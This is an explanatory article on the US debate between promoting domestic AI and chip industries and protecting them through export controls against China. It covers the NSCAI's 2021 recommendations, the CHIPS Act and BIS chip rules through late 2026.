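# Promote or protect: the US debate over running faster or slowing China down in AI

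## What would it mean to run faster, or to slow China down?

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and American strategists disagree about how their country should stay ahead. One approach, which officials call "promote", relies mainly on investment at home, such as research funding, subsidies for chip factories, tax credits and visas for skilled immigrants. The other, which they call "protect", relies mainly on keeping advanced technology from China, especially the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. Most proposals combine the two, so the debate is about how much of each to use and whether one undermines the other. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, took a position in 2021, and every administration since has had to do the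 same.

Outside official documents, people mostly call the two approaches "run faster" and "slow them down". In *Winning the great race on technology*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, Anja Manuel of the Aspen Security Forum compared them to two ways a runner can win a race, by running faster or by hobbling the opponent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), in a report on export controls, took "run faster" to mean innovating quickly enough to stay "a generation or two ahead", and thought this alone would fail against China. *Speed Up America, Slow Down China, or Both?* (2023), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, divides the debaters into a "speed us up" camp and a "slow down China" camp, then argues for doing both.

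### What each approach consists of

The first Trump administration's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020) has two pillars, "promote" and "protect." The promote pillar covers training scientists, attracting inventors, raising research budgets, cutting regulation and making the government a better customer for new technology. For chips, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends public research funding, financial incentives for companies that build leading-edge factories in the United States, immigration rules that let foreign engineers work there, and fewer tariffs that hurt the industry.

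These measures all work by adding money and skilled people, which should give the United States better chips, more data centres and better models than it would otherwise have had, whatever China does. They are also slow. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) pointed out that three years after Congress voted $52 billion for semiconductors, some major factories had timelines running to 2028 or later, and that a shortage of skilled labour and slow permits were holding construction back.

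Since 2025, "promote" has also come to mean exporting American technology. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, put exports alongside research funding and lighter regulation. A few weeks later, Nextgov's *Inside OSTP’s ‘promote’ and ‘protect’ science and tech strategy* (2025) reported that he wanted the rest of the world "running on an AI stack that is ours", meaning American chips, models and software. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) announced new export financing and a World Bank fund to help other countries adopt AI. GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* treats sales abroad and controls as complementary. The two can also conflict. Selling AI chips to a Chinese company promotes American exports but gives China technology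 that protection is meant to withhold.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) groups the protect tools under three headings. Research security means vetting who receives federal research money and who takes part in the work. Under investment screening, one body reviews foreign purchases of American technology companies, and a newer programme restricts American investment in Chinese chips and AI. Export controls, which dominate the argument over AI, require exporters to get a government licence before sending a listed item to a given country or buyer, or for a given use.

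Controls may never stop China from building its own industry, but they can delay it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Re-Balancing the Strategy of Tech Containment* makes that delay the core of the policy, with the US using the time to rebuild its industry and bring allies into line. On this account, protection is worth little without promotion. The institute worries that controls can hide the need for action at home, and RealClearWorld complained that they had too often become "a substitute for strategy".

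### Why the contest centres on chips

AI needs algorithms, data, skilled people and compute, the processing power available to train and run models. The first three are hard to keep inside one country because researchers publish, engineers change jobs, and a finished program can be sent abroad as a file. Rasser (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, saw limited scope for controls on AI beyond specific hardware. Compute is easier to control because it comes mostly from physical chips that very few companies can make.

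Khan counts more than 1,000 steps in making an advanced chip, spread over many countries. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading AI chips but own no factories for them. They send the designs to manufacturers abroad, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. The most advanced kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes it. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the next most advanced kind, argon fluoride (ArF) immersion machines.

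A choke point is an item that a rival needs and that only one country or a few allies can supply. Clear choke points are rare. Rasser's example was chipmaking equipment, which China buys from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies. He saw much less opportunity for this kind of control in biotechnology or quantum computing. The best choke point in chipmaking, lithography machines, is Dutch, so an American ban on them does little unless the Netherlands and Japan go along.

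The United States also depends on foreign chip factories. By Rasser's figures, its share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2022. Khan warned in 2021 that if a crisis cut Nvidia and AMD off from foreign factories, they would be unable to produce the most advanced chips. This dependence is why factory subsidies rank so high among the promote tools.

Denying China chips is different from denying it the tools to make them, though people often conflate the two. Khan recommended refusing China the advanced tools while broadly permitting sales of chips for peaceful commercial use. The theory is that a country that can't make advanced chips will keep buying them, so the seller keeps some leverage over what the buyer does. Denying the chips too would cut Chinese compute sooner, but it would also give every Chinese AI company a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers.

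China had been trying for years to reduce its dependence, with subsidies that Khan put at $15 billion a year. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes an effort to localise nearly every major segment of the supply chain. Brookings attributes Chinese AI companies' shortage of compute relative to American ones to export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and far less capital. Controls on chipmaking tools presumably explain part of the weakness of the domestic chips but not the lack of capital, so protection doesn't account for the whole gap.

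### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls. A company that wants to ship a listed item applies to BIS and names the item, the buyer and the use. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives officials nine days to approve the application, return it, announce that they intend to refuse it, or send it to other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal, and any that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection.

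If the departments disagree, the application goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes by majority. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, not counting time spent on steps such as checking the buyer.

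Few cases get that far. In fiscal year 2017, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, 336 applications reached the Operating Committee, which decided 112 of them without agreement among the departments. Only 17 went to the next level. The Operating Committee's chair is a BIS employee, so the final decision usually rests with the Commerce Department, which also has the job of increasing American exports. The House committee's Republican majority considered this a serious flaw.

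Licensing decisions depend heavily on the reviewers' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The starting point also affects whether companies apply. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) records that BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. An approved licence covers only the goods, parties and uses it names, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

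American controls also cover goods that never enter the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains the two main tools. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that American firms may supply only with a licence. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology. A factory in Taiwan that uses American equipment, for example, can need Washington's permission to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

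Buyers can get around these controls through diversion or remote access. Diversion means moving controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through a third country or a front company. Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad, so no chip has to reach China. Rasser cited press reports in 2023 that Chinese entities were already training models on rented Nvidia chips they could not legally import.

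Licensing delays can hurt sellers even when their applications are approved, because a customer who gets tired of waiting may buy from a foreign supplier. Congress wants most applications settled in about 30 days, according to the statute on GovInfo. Exporters surveyed for CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* said reviews were taking longer and had become less transparent.

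### An invented example

A made-up example shows how the two approaches interact. Suppose American compute stands at 100 units and Chinese compute at 20, and both grow 50% a year. After three years both countries have far more compute, but the ratio between them is still 5.0. The table compares this baseline with three policies.

| Invented case | US growth per year | Chinese growth per year | US-to-China ratio after 3 years | Years until China reaches 100 |
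|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Promotion works | 60% | 50% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Controls work, no side effects | 50% | 30% | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Controls work, with side effects | 48% | 45% | 5.3 | 4.3 |

If controls cut Chinese growth to 30% and have no other effect, the US-to-China ratio reaches 7.7, well above the 6.1 under promotion. But if controls also cost American firms revenue, which trims US growth to 48%, and spur Chinese substitutes, which brings Chinese growth back up to 45%, the ratio drops to 5.3 and promotion does better.

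The revenue effect arises because designing a new generation of chips costs a great deal and making each extra chip costs comparatively little, so sales of the current generation pay for the next one. A company that loses its Chinese customers has less to spend on research. ITIF, a think tank, accepts that export controls have this effect, and says the worst case is when China gets an equivalent product anyway, from its own industry or another country, because then only the American firm has lost. But it also argues that subsidised Chinese competitors take sales from American firms, which reduces the same research budgets if nobody slows those competitors down.

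Controls can push China to develop substitutes, but only the extra effort they provoke should count against them, and it is hard to work out what China would have done anyway. The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before these controls.

With the numbers above, substitutes account for nearly all of the fall in the ratio. Lost revenue alone would lower it from 7.7 to 7.4, while substitutes alone would lower it to 5.5. If US growth stays at 48%, controls still beat promotion as long as they hold Chinese growth below about 39%. Different invented numbers would move that threshold.

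The two approaches can also reinforce each other. If promotion lifted US growth to 60% while controls held China's to 30%, the ratio after three years would be 9.3, higher than either would achieve alone. Khan argued that public research money could compensate firms for sales lost to controls and help persuade allies to join in. The White House said in 2020 that companies invest more in new technology when they expect the government to protect it from theft.

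So far the example has measured the lead as the ratio of US to Chinese compute at a given moment. The last column gives the lead in years, counting how long it will take China to reach the compute the United States has today. People who follow chip factories tend to measure it this way. Khan, for example, put China's best production in early 2021 three generations and six years behind the state of the art.

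Promotion doesn't change the date in the last column, since China still reaches 100 units after about 4.0 years. Controls without side effects delay that date to 6.1 years, and even the leaky controls in the bottom row delay it by a few months. Someone who cares about the date should therefore favor controls more than someone who cares about the ratio. Supporters of promotion reply that the United States will also have advanced by then. In the promotion case, it will have about 650 units when China reaches 100, compared with 500 under no new policy.

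Delaying China by two years would matter a great deal if some level of compute makes a dangerous military use possible, even if the United States is far ahead by the time China reaches that level. The Foreign Policy Research Institute would use the time to work on Taiwan's defences and American factories. But the institute also warns that controls can push supply chains to reorganise without the United States, and once China has learned to do without a choke point, the United States can't use it again. The dispute between running faster and slowing China down depends largely on how much revenue American firms lose, how much faster Chinese substitutes arrive, and what anyone does with the delay.

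## What did the National Security Commission on AI recommend in 2021?

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States should develop AI to meet its security needs. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense under Presidents Obama and Trump, was vice chair. The other 13 members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, and Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The commission approved its final report unanimously and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

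The commission recommended both promotion and protection, but gave promotion priority. NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, which covers technology protection, calls the ability to out-innovate competitors the "dominant component" of any American strategy. The purpose of controls was to slow competitors down.

### The 2019 interim report

The commissioners had already taken much of this position in NSCAI's *Interim Report* (November 2019). They agreed that the government should keep using export controls to protect American and allied hardware, above all chipmaking equipment. About 90% of that industry was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The commissioners insisted that the allies take part, because they expected unilateral controls to hurt American firms and push research abroad without measurably affecting what a rival could buy. They also thought the government might have to pair equipment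 controls with more money for chip research.

The commission was less sure what to do about AI software. The Commerce Department was then considering controls on technologies such as computer vision and speech recognition. The commission doubted that a list of controlled items could work for something with so many uses, and suggested looking more closely at who was buying an item and how they planned to use it.

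Companies and universities had warned the commissioners that the American and Chinese AI industries could not separate without economic costs. They also warned that withholding hardware or know-how might speed up China's own development, or hand the Chinese market to firms from other countries. They stood to lose from controls, though that doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Elegant (2019), in *Collaborate or Isolate?* in Fortune, quoted Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, who thought visa restrictions on Chinese students and scientists affected research far more than trade embargoes did. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, welcomed the interim report's proposals for promoting American AI. Its *Congressional Commission Highlights Priorities for Advancing AI* (2019) picked out the calls for research funding and workforce development.

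### What the commission wanted to build

The final report set the goal of staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Khan estimated that China's best production was three generations and six years behind, or about two years per generation, so the commission's goal amounted to a lead of roughly four years. China was already further behind than that, but the factories it trailed were in Taiwan and South Korea. In the Hoover Institution's *Eric Schmidt Talks About The Great Sino-US Tech War* (2021), a podcast interview two weeks after the report came out, Schmidt said that American manufacturers had largely failed to match TSMC's 5-nanometre chips. The commission warned that the United States was "110 miles", the distance between Taiwan and the Chinese mainland, from losing most of its cutting-edge chips.

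The commission therefore proposed a 40% refundable tax credit for investment in American chip manufacturing. If a refundable credit is larger than a company's tax bill, the government pays the difference in cash, which helps a firm that has to spend for years before a factory earns anything. The commission also asked for about $12 billion over five years for chip research. Schmidt estimated that the whole chip strategy would cost $30 billion to $40 billion, and didn't expect private investors to put that much into American factories without some federal guarantee. Congress passed a smaller credit in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act.

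The commission separately proposed $40 billion for AI research and development. NSCAI's *Final Report* called for doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026, which implies a starting point of only about $1 billion in 2021. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the commission also wanted the Defense Department's AI research budget to reach $8 billion a year by 2025. The $40 billion is presumably the sum of these two targets. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, the commission called the $40 billion a "modest down payment" and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending.

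Some of the research money would go through a new National Technology Foundation, which Schmidt described as a way to move inventions from the lab to the market. The commission also wanted to triple the number of national AI research institutes and give researchers across the country access to cloud computing and training data. It proposed thousands of new fellowships and easier access to visas and green cards for highly skilled immigrants. A council under the Vice President would coordinate the strategy.

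### Four principles and a three-part test

The commission drafted an executive order on technology protection for the President to sign and published it in *Blueprint for Action*, the detailed proposals that accompany the chapter. The draft sets out four principles.

The commission's first point is that export controls cannot replace investment and innovation. Controls are meant to slow competitors, "not stop them in their tracks", so the United States has to use the time gained to keep investing and innovating.

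The second is that the government should plan promotion and protection together. Whenever it imposes a control, it should also consider research funding or new markets to offset part of American firms' losses. In lithography, for example, if the tax credit led companies to build more chip factories in the United States, their orders for machines could replace some of the Chinese orders that toolmakers had to turn down. The commissioners thought this would matter especially to allied governments, which might hesitate to hurt an important domestic company for Washington's sake.

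The third principle is that controls should be targeted, strategic and coordinated with allies. The draft order turns this into a test with three parts:

1. The control must focus on a choke point, where it will have a strategic effect on a competitor's security capabilities and a smaller effect on American industry.
2. It must have a clear strategic objective, and officials must take into account how much it would cost the competitor to create a domestic alternative and how long that would take.
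3. The United States must coordinate it with key allies that can produce the same technology, so that the competitor can't simply buy from them.

The hardest part of the test is estimating how soon a rival could build its own version. If that would take fifteen years, a control delays the rival for a long time, but if it would take three, American firms may permanently lose the market in exchange for a short delay. An official deciding on a licence can't reliably predict how long it will take, because that depends on engineering that hasn't happened yet and on how much the rival government is willing to spend.

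The fourth principle is to use export controls sparingly but broaden the screening of foreign investment. The commission expected screening to harm American industry less than export controls would, as long as officials cleared harmless deals quickly. It wanted investors from China, Russia and a few other countries to disclose even minority stakes in American companies working on sensitive technologies such as AI and chips. Such disclosure was still largely voluntary.

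### Why machines, and not algorithms or chips

Algorithms fail the first part of the test, because they were already so widely available and in commercial use that the commission thought export controls would probably be ineffective. Schmidt argued the same on the podcast, saying that software "leaks" in both directions and that neither country keeps an advantage for long. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* also found new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms and most datasets unnecessary. Trained models are a harder case, since anyone who steals one has more or less the finished product. The commission recognised this, but its remedy was better cybersecurity at research institutions.

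The commission also warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably substantially damage the American chip industry and could leave the United States less competitive overall.

Chipmaking equipment looked like a much more promising target for export controls. China bought 29% of the world's imports of it between 2014 and 2018. That share also shows how much business the toolmakers had to lose. None of the largest or most sophisticated manufacturers were Chinese. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for sales to China of EUV and ArF immersion lithography machines, and of specialised parts for the EUV machines, such as light sources and mirrors.

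The case for choosing these machines came largely from CSET. In January 2021, Khan, whose policy brief the commission cited, had recommended a presumption of denial for the same two types. He argued that China was trying to build an advanced chip industry against market forces, and that the allies could use these choke points to prevent it. EUV machines were the only ones that could mass-produce 5-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). ArF immersion machines were the only other kind that could mass-produce chips at 28 nanometres or below.

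Including ArF immersion machines made the proposal broader than the word "targeted" suggests. Chips of 28 nanometres go into cars and household electronics as well as military equipment, so denying China the machines would affect a good deal of ordinary manufacturing. The commissioners also expected the policy to weaken some of China's less advanced production by making equipment harder to repair.

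The commission's plan depended on Dutch cooperation. In 2019 the US government had pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker. The contract expired before delivery, and the Dutch government had not said whether it would approve future sales. Many allies also lacked the legal power to impose their own controls and left such decisions to bodies like the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 42 states that works by consensus and includes Russia. The commission urged these allies to change their laws. If existing controls failed to slow China, it suggested considering controls on other chipmaking tools, such as atomic layer etching machines, in cooperation with Japan and the United Kingdom.

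The commission recommended much lighter controls on high-end AI chips. A company selling them to China would have to certify that nobody would use them for designated human rights abuses, and send BIS a quarterly report listing the items, quantities and buyers. The commissioners conceded that such rules would not keep technology from a determined adversary. In 2019 they had suggested that scrutinizing end uses would suit AI better than listing controlled items, but by 2021 they saw such scrutiny mainly as a way to stop American firms from taking part in abuses such as mass surveillance.

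This leniency was in line with CSET's view that AI chips were "not yet a promising target", though much of the later argument has been about Nvidia's chips. Because a ban on chips pushes a country to make its own, CSET wanted the equipment controls in place first, so that a later control on chips would have more effect. Under the commission's plan, a Chinese company could still have bought thousands of the best American chips to train a model, provided the seller signed the certificate. BIS ruled this out in October 2022 with broad controls on the chips themselves.

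### The argument in 2021

The commission described a difficult choice between protecting too little, which would give competitors unacceptable access to sensitive technology, and protecting too much, which could stifle innovation at home. It thought the government had been protecting too little. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 the department had not identified any. The expert committee that was supposed to advise it did not meet between June 2018 and May 2020. The commission wanted short initial lists of these technologies by the end of 2021.

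In *The Sino-American Race for Technology Leadership*, an article for War on the Rocks, former American diplomat Ferial Ara Saeed (2021) worried about over-protection under the same law. She pointed out that in November 2018 the Commerce Department had proposed controls on 14 categories of technology, broad enough to cover all of AI and quantum computing. Companies then had to plan around rules that might never arrive. She argued that actual and expected regulation was driving export revenue, scientists and venture capital to America's competitors.

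Saeed's strongest evidence is about revenue. The American chip industry spent about $40 billion on research in 2018 out of $220 billion in revenue, and by her account stood to lose $50 billion in revenue if supply chains continued to separate. If research stayed at the same share of revenue, that loss would cut research spending by about $9 billion. The commission's $12 billion for chip research comes to $2.4 billion a year, which would replace only about a quarter of the lost research spending if the $50 billion were an annual figure. The comparison is rough, and somewhat unfair to the commission because Saeed's $50 billion reflects a much wider break with China than the equipment controls the commission proposed, but it does show why the industry was nervous. Saeed also recounts that in 2020 the Defense Department vetoed a proposal to tighten export controls because it was worried about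 its own suppliers' research budgets.

I find some of her other figures less useful.

She notes that the American share of global startup and venture capital activity fell from 95% in the mid-1990s to about half. That decline began long before the 2018 law, so it is poor evidence against the law. Chinese venture investment in the United States fell by about $2 billion in 2019, which fits her account better.

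Saeed thought controls deserved "a supporting role", and she praised the commission's ideas for a more tailored approach. She objected that the Trump administration and Congress had made restrictions the main policy. Like the commission, she ranked promotion above protection.

In public, leading commissioners emphasised promotion even more than their report did. In the Hoover Institution interview, Schmidt said of key semiconductor technologies that "we should probably limit their access", a much softer position than a presumption of denial. He called a full decoupling of trade "crazy" because it would raise American prices and hurt both countries. He also opposed banning Chinese graduate students, arguing that top American research depends on foreign talent. He credited the Trump administration with recognising that the strategy had to change, but thought its tactics had mostly failed.

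*Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021) reports on an Atlantic Council event in April 2021 at which Work and Catz spoke. Catz complained that the United States had no national technology strategy, while Work advised limiting export controls and easing "Buy American" requirements because such controls and requirements can put off allies. His advice is in some tension with the lithography plan, which called for the Dutch and Japanese governments to turn away a major customer. The commission hoped that orders from new American factories would make up for some of the lost sales, but that depended on Congress paying for the factories.

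## How has US chip policy moved between the two since 2022?

Congress funded much of the commission's factory plan in August 2022. Two months later BIS imposed controls on AI chips far stricter than any the commission had recommended, and it kept tightening them until January 2025. The second Trump administration then loosened some controls and began promoting exports of American AI, including some sales to China. During 2026 the administration has moved partly back towards protection, and Congress may soon go further.

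### 2022: factory money, then controls

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on August 9, 2022, is the largest "promote" measure of the period. It provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in incentives for factories and $11 billion for Commerce Department research programmes. It also created a 25% refundable tax credit for investment in chip factories, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025, close to the 40% the commission wanted. The law also had a protective side, since companies that took grants had to agree not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China for ten years.

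Congress was less generous with research. The act authorised large budgets for the science agencies, but this only permitted the spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. For 2024, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about $9 billion.

The factories have had mixed results. TSMC, which was awarded $6.6 billion, started making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024. In October 2025 it produced its first wafer there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, although the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. TSMC had announced the Arizona project in 2020, so the act is only partly responsible for it. Its factories in Taiwan have since moved on to 2-nanometre chips. Intel, which won the largest award, has postponed its Ohio factories from 2025 to 2030 or later. In August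 2025 the government converted grants it had not yet paid Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company.

The White House changed the aim of protection the month after the act became law. On September 16, 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips, as the commission had wanted, was no longer enough, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal gives officials no point at which to stop adding controls, as a fixed lead would, because almost any control that hurts China more than the United States widens the lead.

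BIS issued the matching rule on October 7, 2022. Exporters now needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse, to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the main chips for training AI models, exceeded both. Toolmakers needed a licence to supply Chinese factories that made advanced chips, including processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. BIS also barred American citizens, residents and companies from helping such factories without a licence, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from some Chinese plants within days.

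The rule's controls on chipmaking tools met the commission's three-part test fairly well. The commission had used tools as its example of a choke point, and BIS left alone Chinese factories making 28-nanometre chips, which the commission's lithography plan would have hurt. The AI chips were also a choke point, because China had no comparable supplier, but the cost to American industry was substantial. Nvidia said China accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue before the controls.

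The rule did worse on the other two conditions. BIS named a strategic objective, holding back China's military modernisation, but published no estimate of how long China would need to build substitutes. It also acted before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to do the same. Both reportedly reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023, and Japan's controls took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. In the meantime, Chinese factories could buy machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron that American firms could not sell them. They kept stockpiling where the rules still allowed it, and China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 36% in 2024.

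### Closing the gaps, 2023 to January 2025

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by redesigning its chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a licence only for chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power but had slower links. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on link speed and relied instead on a score called total processing performance (TPP) and a measure of a chip's performance relative to its area.

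A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule? | Under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
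| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No |

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, with a TPP just under the 2,400 threshold for one of them. The H20 is weak for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed, which BIS had not limited, matters a great deal for running a finished model.

The 2023 rule also closed geographic gaps. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a package that aimed to restrict both China's purchases of high-end chips and its ability to make them. BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Otherwise, a Chinese firm could have had its chips delivered to a subsidiary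 in Singapore.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, and to 24 types of chipmaking tools. The bureau exempted toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands from the new rule on foreign-made equipment because those countries had their own controls. By then allied coordination was closer to what the commission had asked for.

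Two more rules followed in Biden's last week. One covered foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Analysts had found TSMC-made chips inside a Huawei AI processor, though Huawei had been on the Entity List for years. Unless it could show otherwise, a foundry now had to presume that any advanced processor it made was a data-centre AI chip and so needed a licence for China. It could show this if, for example, the government had approved the designer, or a trusted company had packaged the chip and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

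The other was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips freely, most other countries could buy them up to a cap, and China and other countries under arms embargo still could not buy them. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models, whereas the commission had left the protection of weights to cybersecurity.

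The Diffusion Rule was mainly a "protect" measure, though it had a "promote" element. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, points out that buyers who accepted security conditions would get access to large clusters of chips and to the most advanced American models. But a country under a cap could also decide to buy Chinese chips as insurance. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that industry and American partners had protested.

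### 2025: selling American AI abroad

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" packages of American chips, models, software and security, with government help on financing. That November the department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both steps fit the newer meaning of "promote", which is selling American technology abroad.

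US policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The ban lasted only three months, but it cost American firms money and gave China more reason to back its own chipmakers.

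Controls also became part of trade bargaining. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have covered thousands of subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended the change under a truce in which China also suspended some of its controls on rare earths. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set an end date of November 9, 2026, but a document list in PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* shows that BIS has since extended the suspension.

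### January 2026: conditional sales of the H200

The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, with the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. In January BIS switched from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review of license applications for the chip. To qualify for this review, a chip needs a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall under both limits, but Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds the TPP limit at about 36,000.

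The Bureau of Industry and Security attached several conditions, most of them meant to keep Chinese orders from displacing American ones:

- The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American buyers need.
- Total shipments of a model to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep forbidden users from renting the chips, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
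- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

The volume condition is looser than it looks, because it still lets China buy a great deal of compute. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000. American companies would also have newer chips, so the overall gap would be wider than two to one. In 2021 the commission had proposed even lighter conditions, with a certificate about human rights and a quarterly report. On chips, the 2026 policy is stricter than the commission's advice but much closer to it than the 2022 rule was.

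The requirement for testing in the United States also allows the government to collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. A January 14 proclamation put a 25% tariff on those imports, with an exemption for chips that American data centres will use. The tariff sends a quarter of the chips' import value to the Treasury rather than to the American research that supporters of selling to China say the revenue pays for.

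Permission to sell chips to China has not led to steady sales. In December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

### November 2026: rented chips and third countries

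The Diffusion Rule had restated the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so after the US dropped the rule in May 2025, it was unclear whether the requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors.

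A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in somebody else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule on such rentals on November 16, and it took effect on November 19. Such a rule binds companies at once, and the agency takes comments afterwards. According to the BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the government's term for AI under a recent executive order.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

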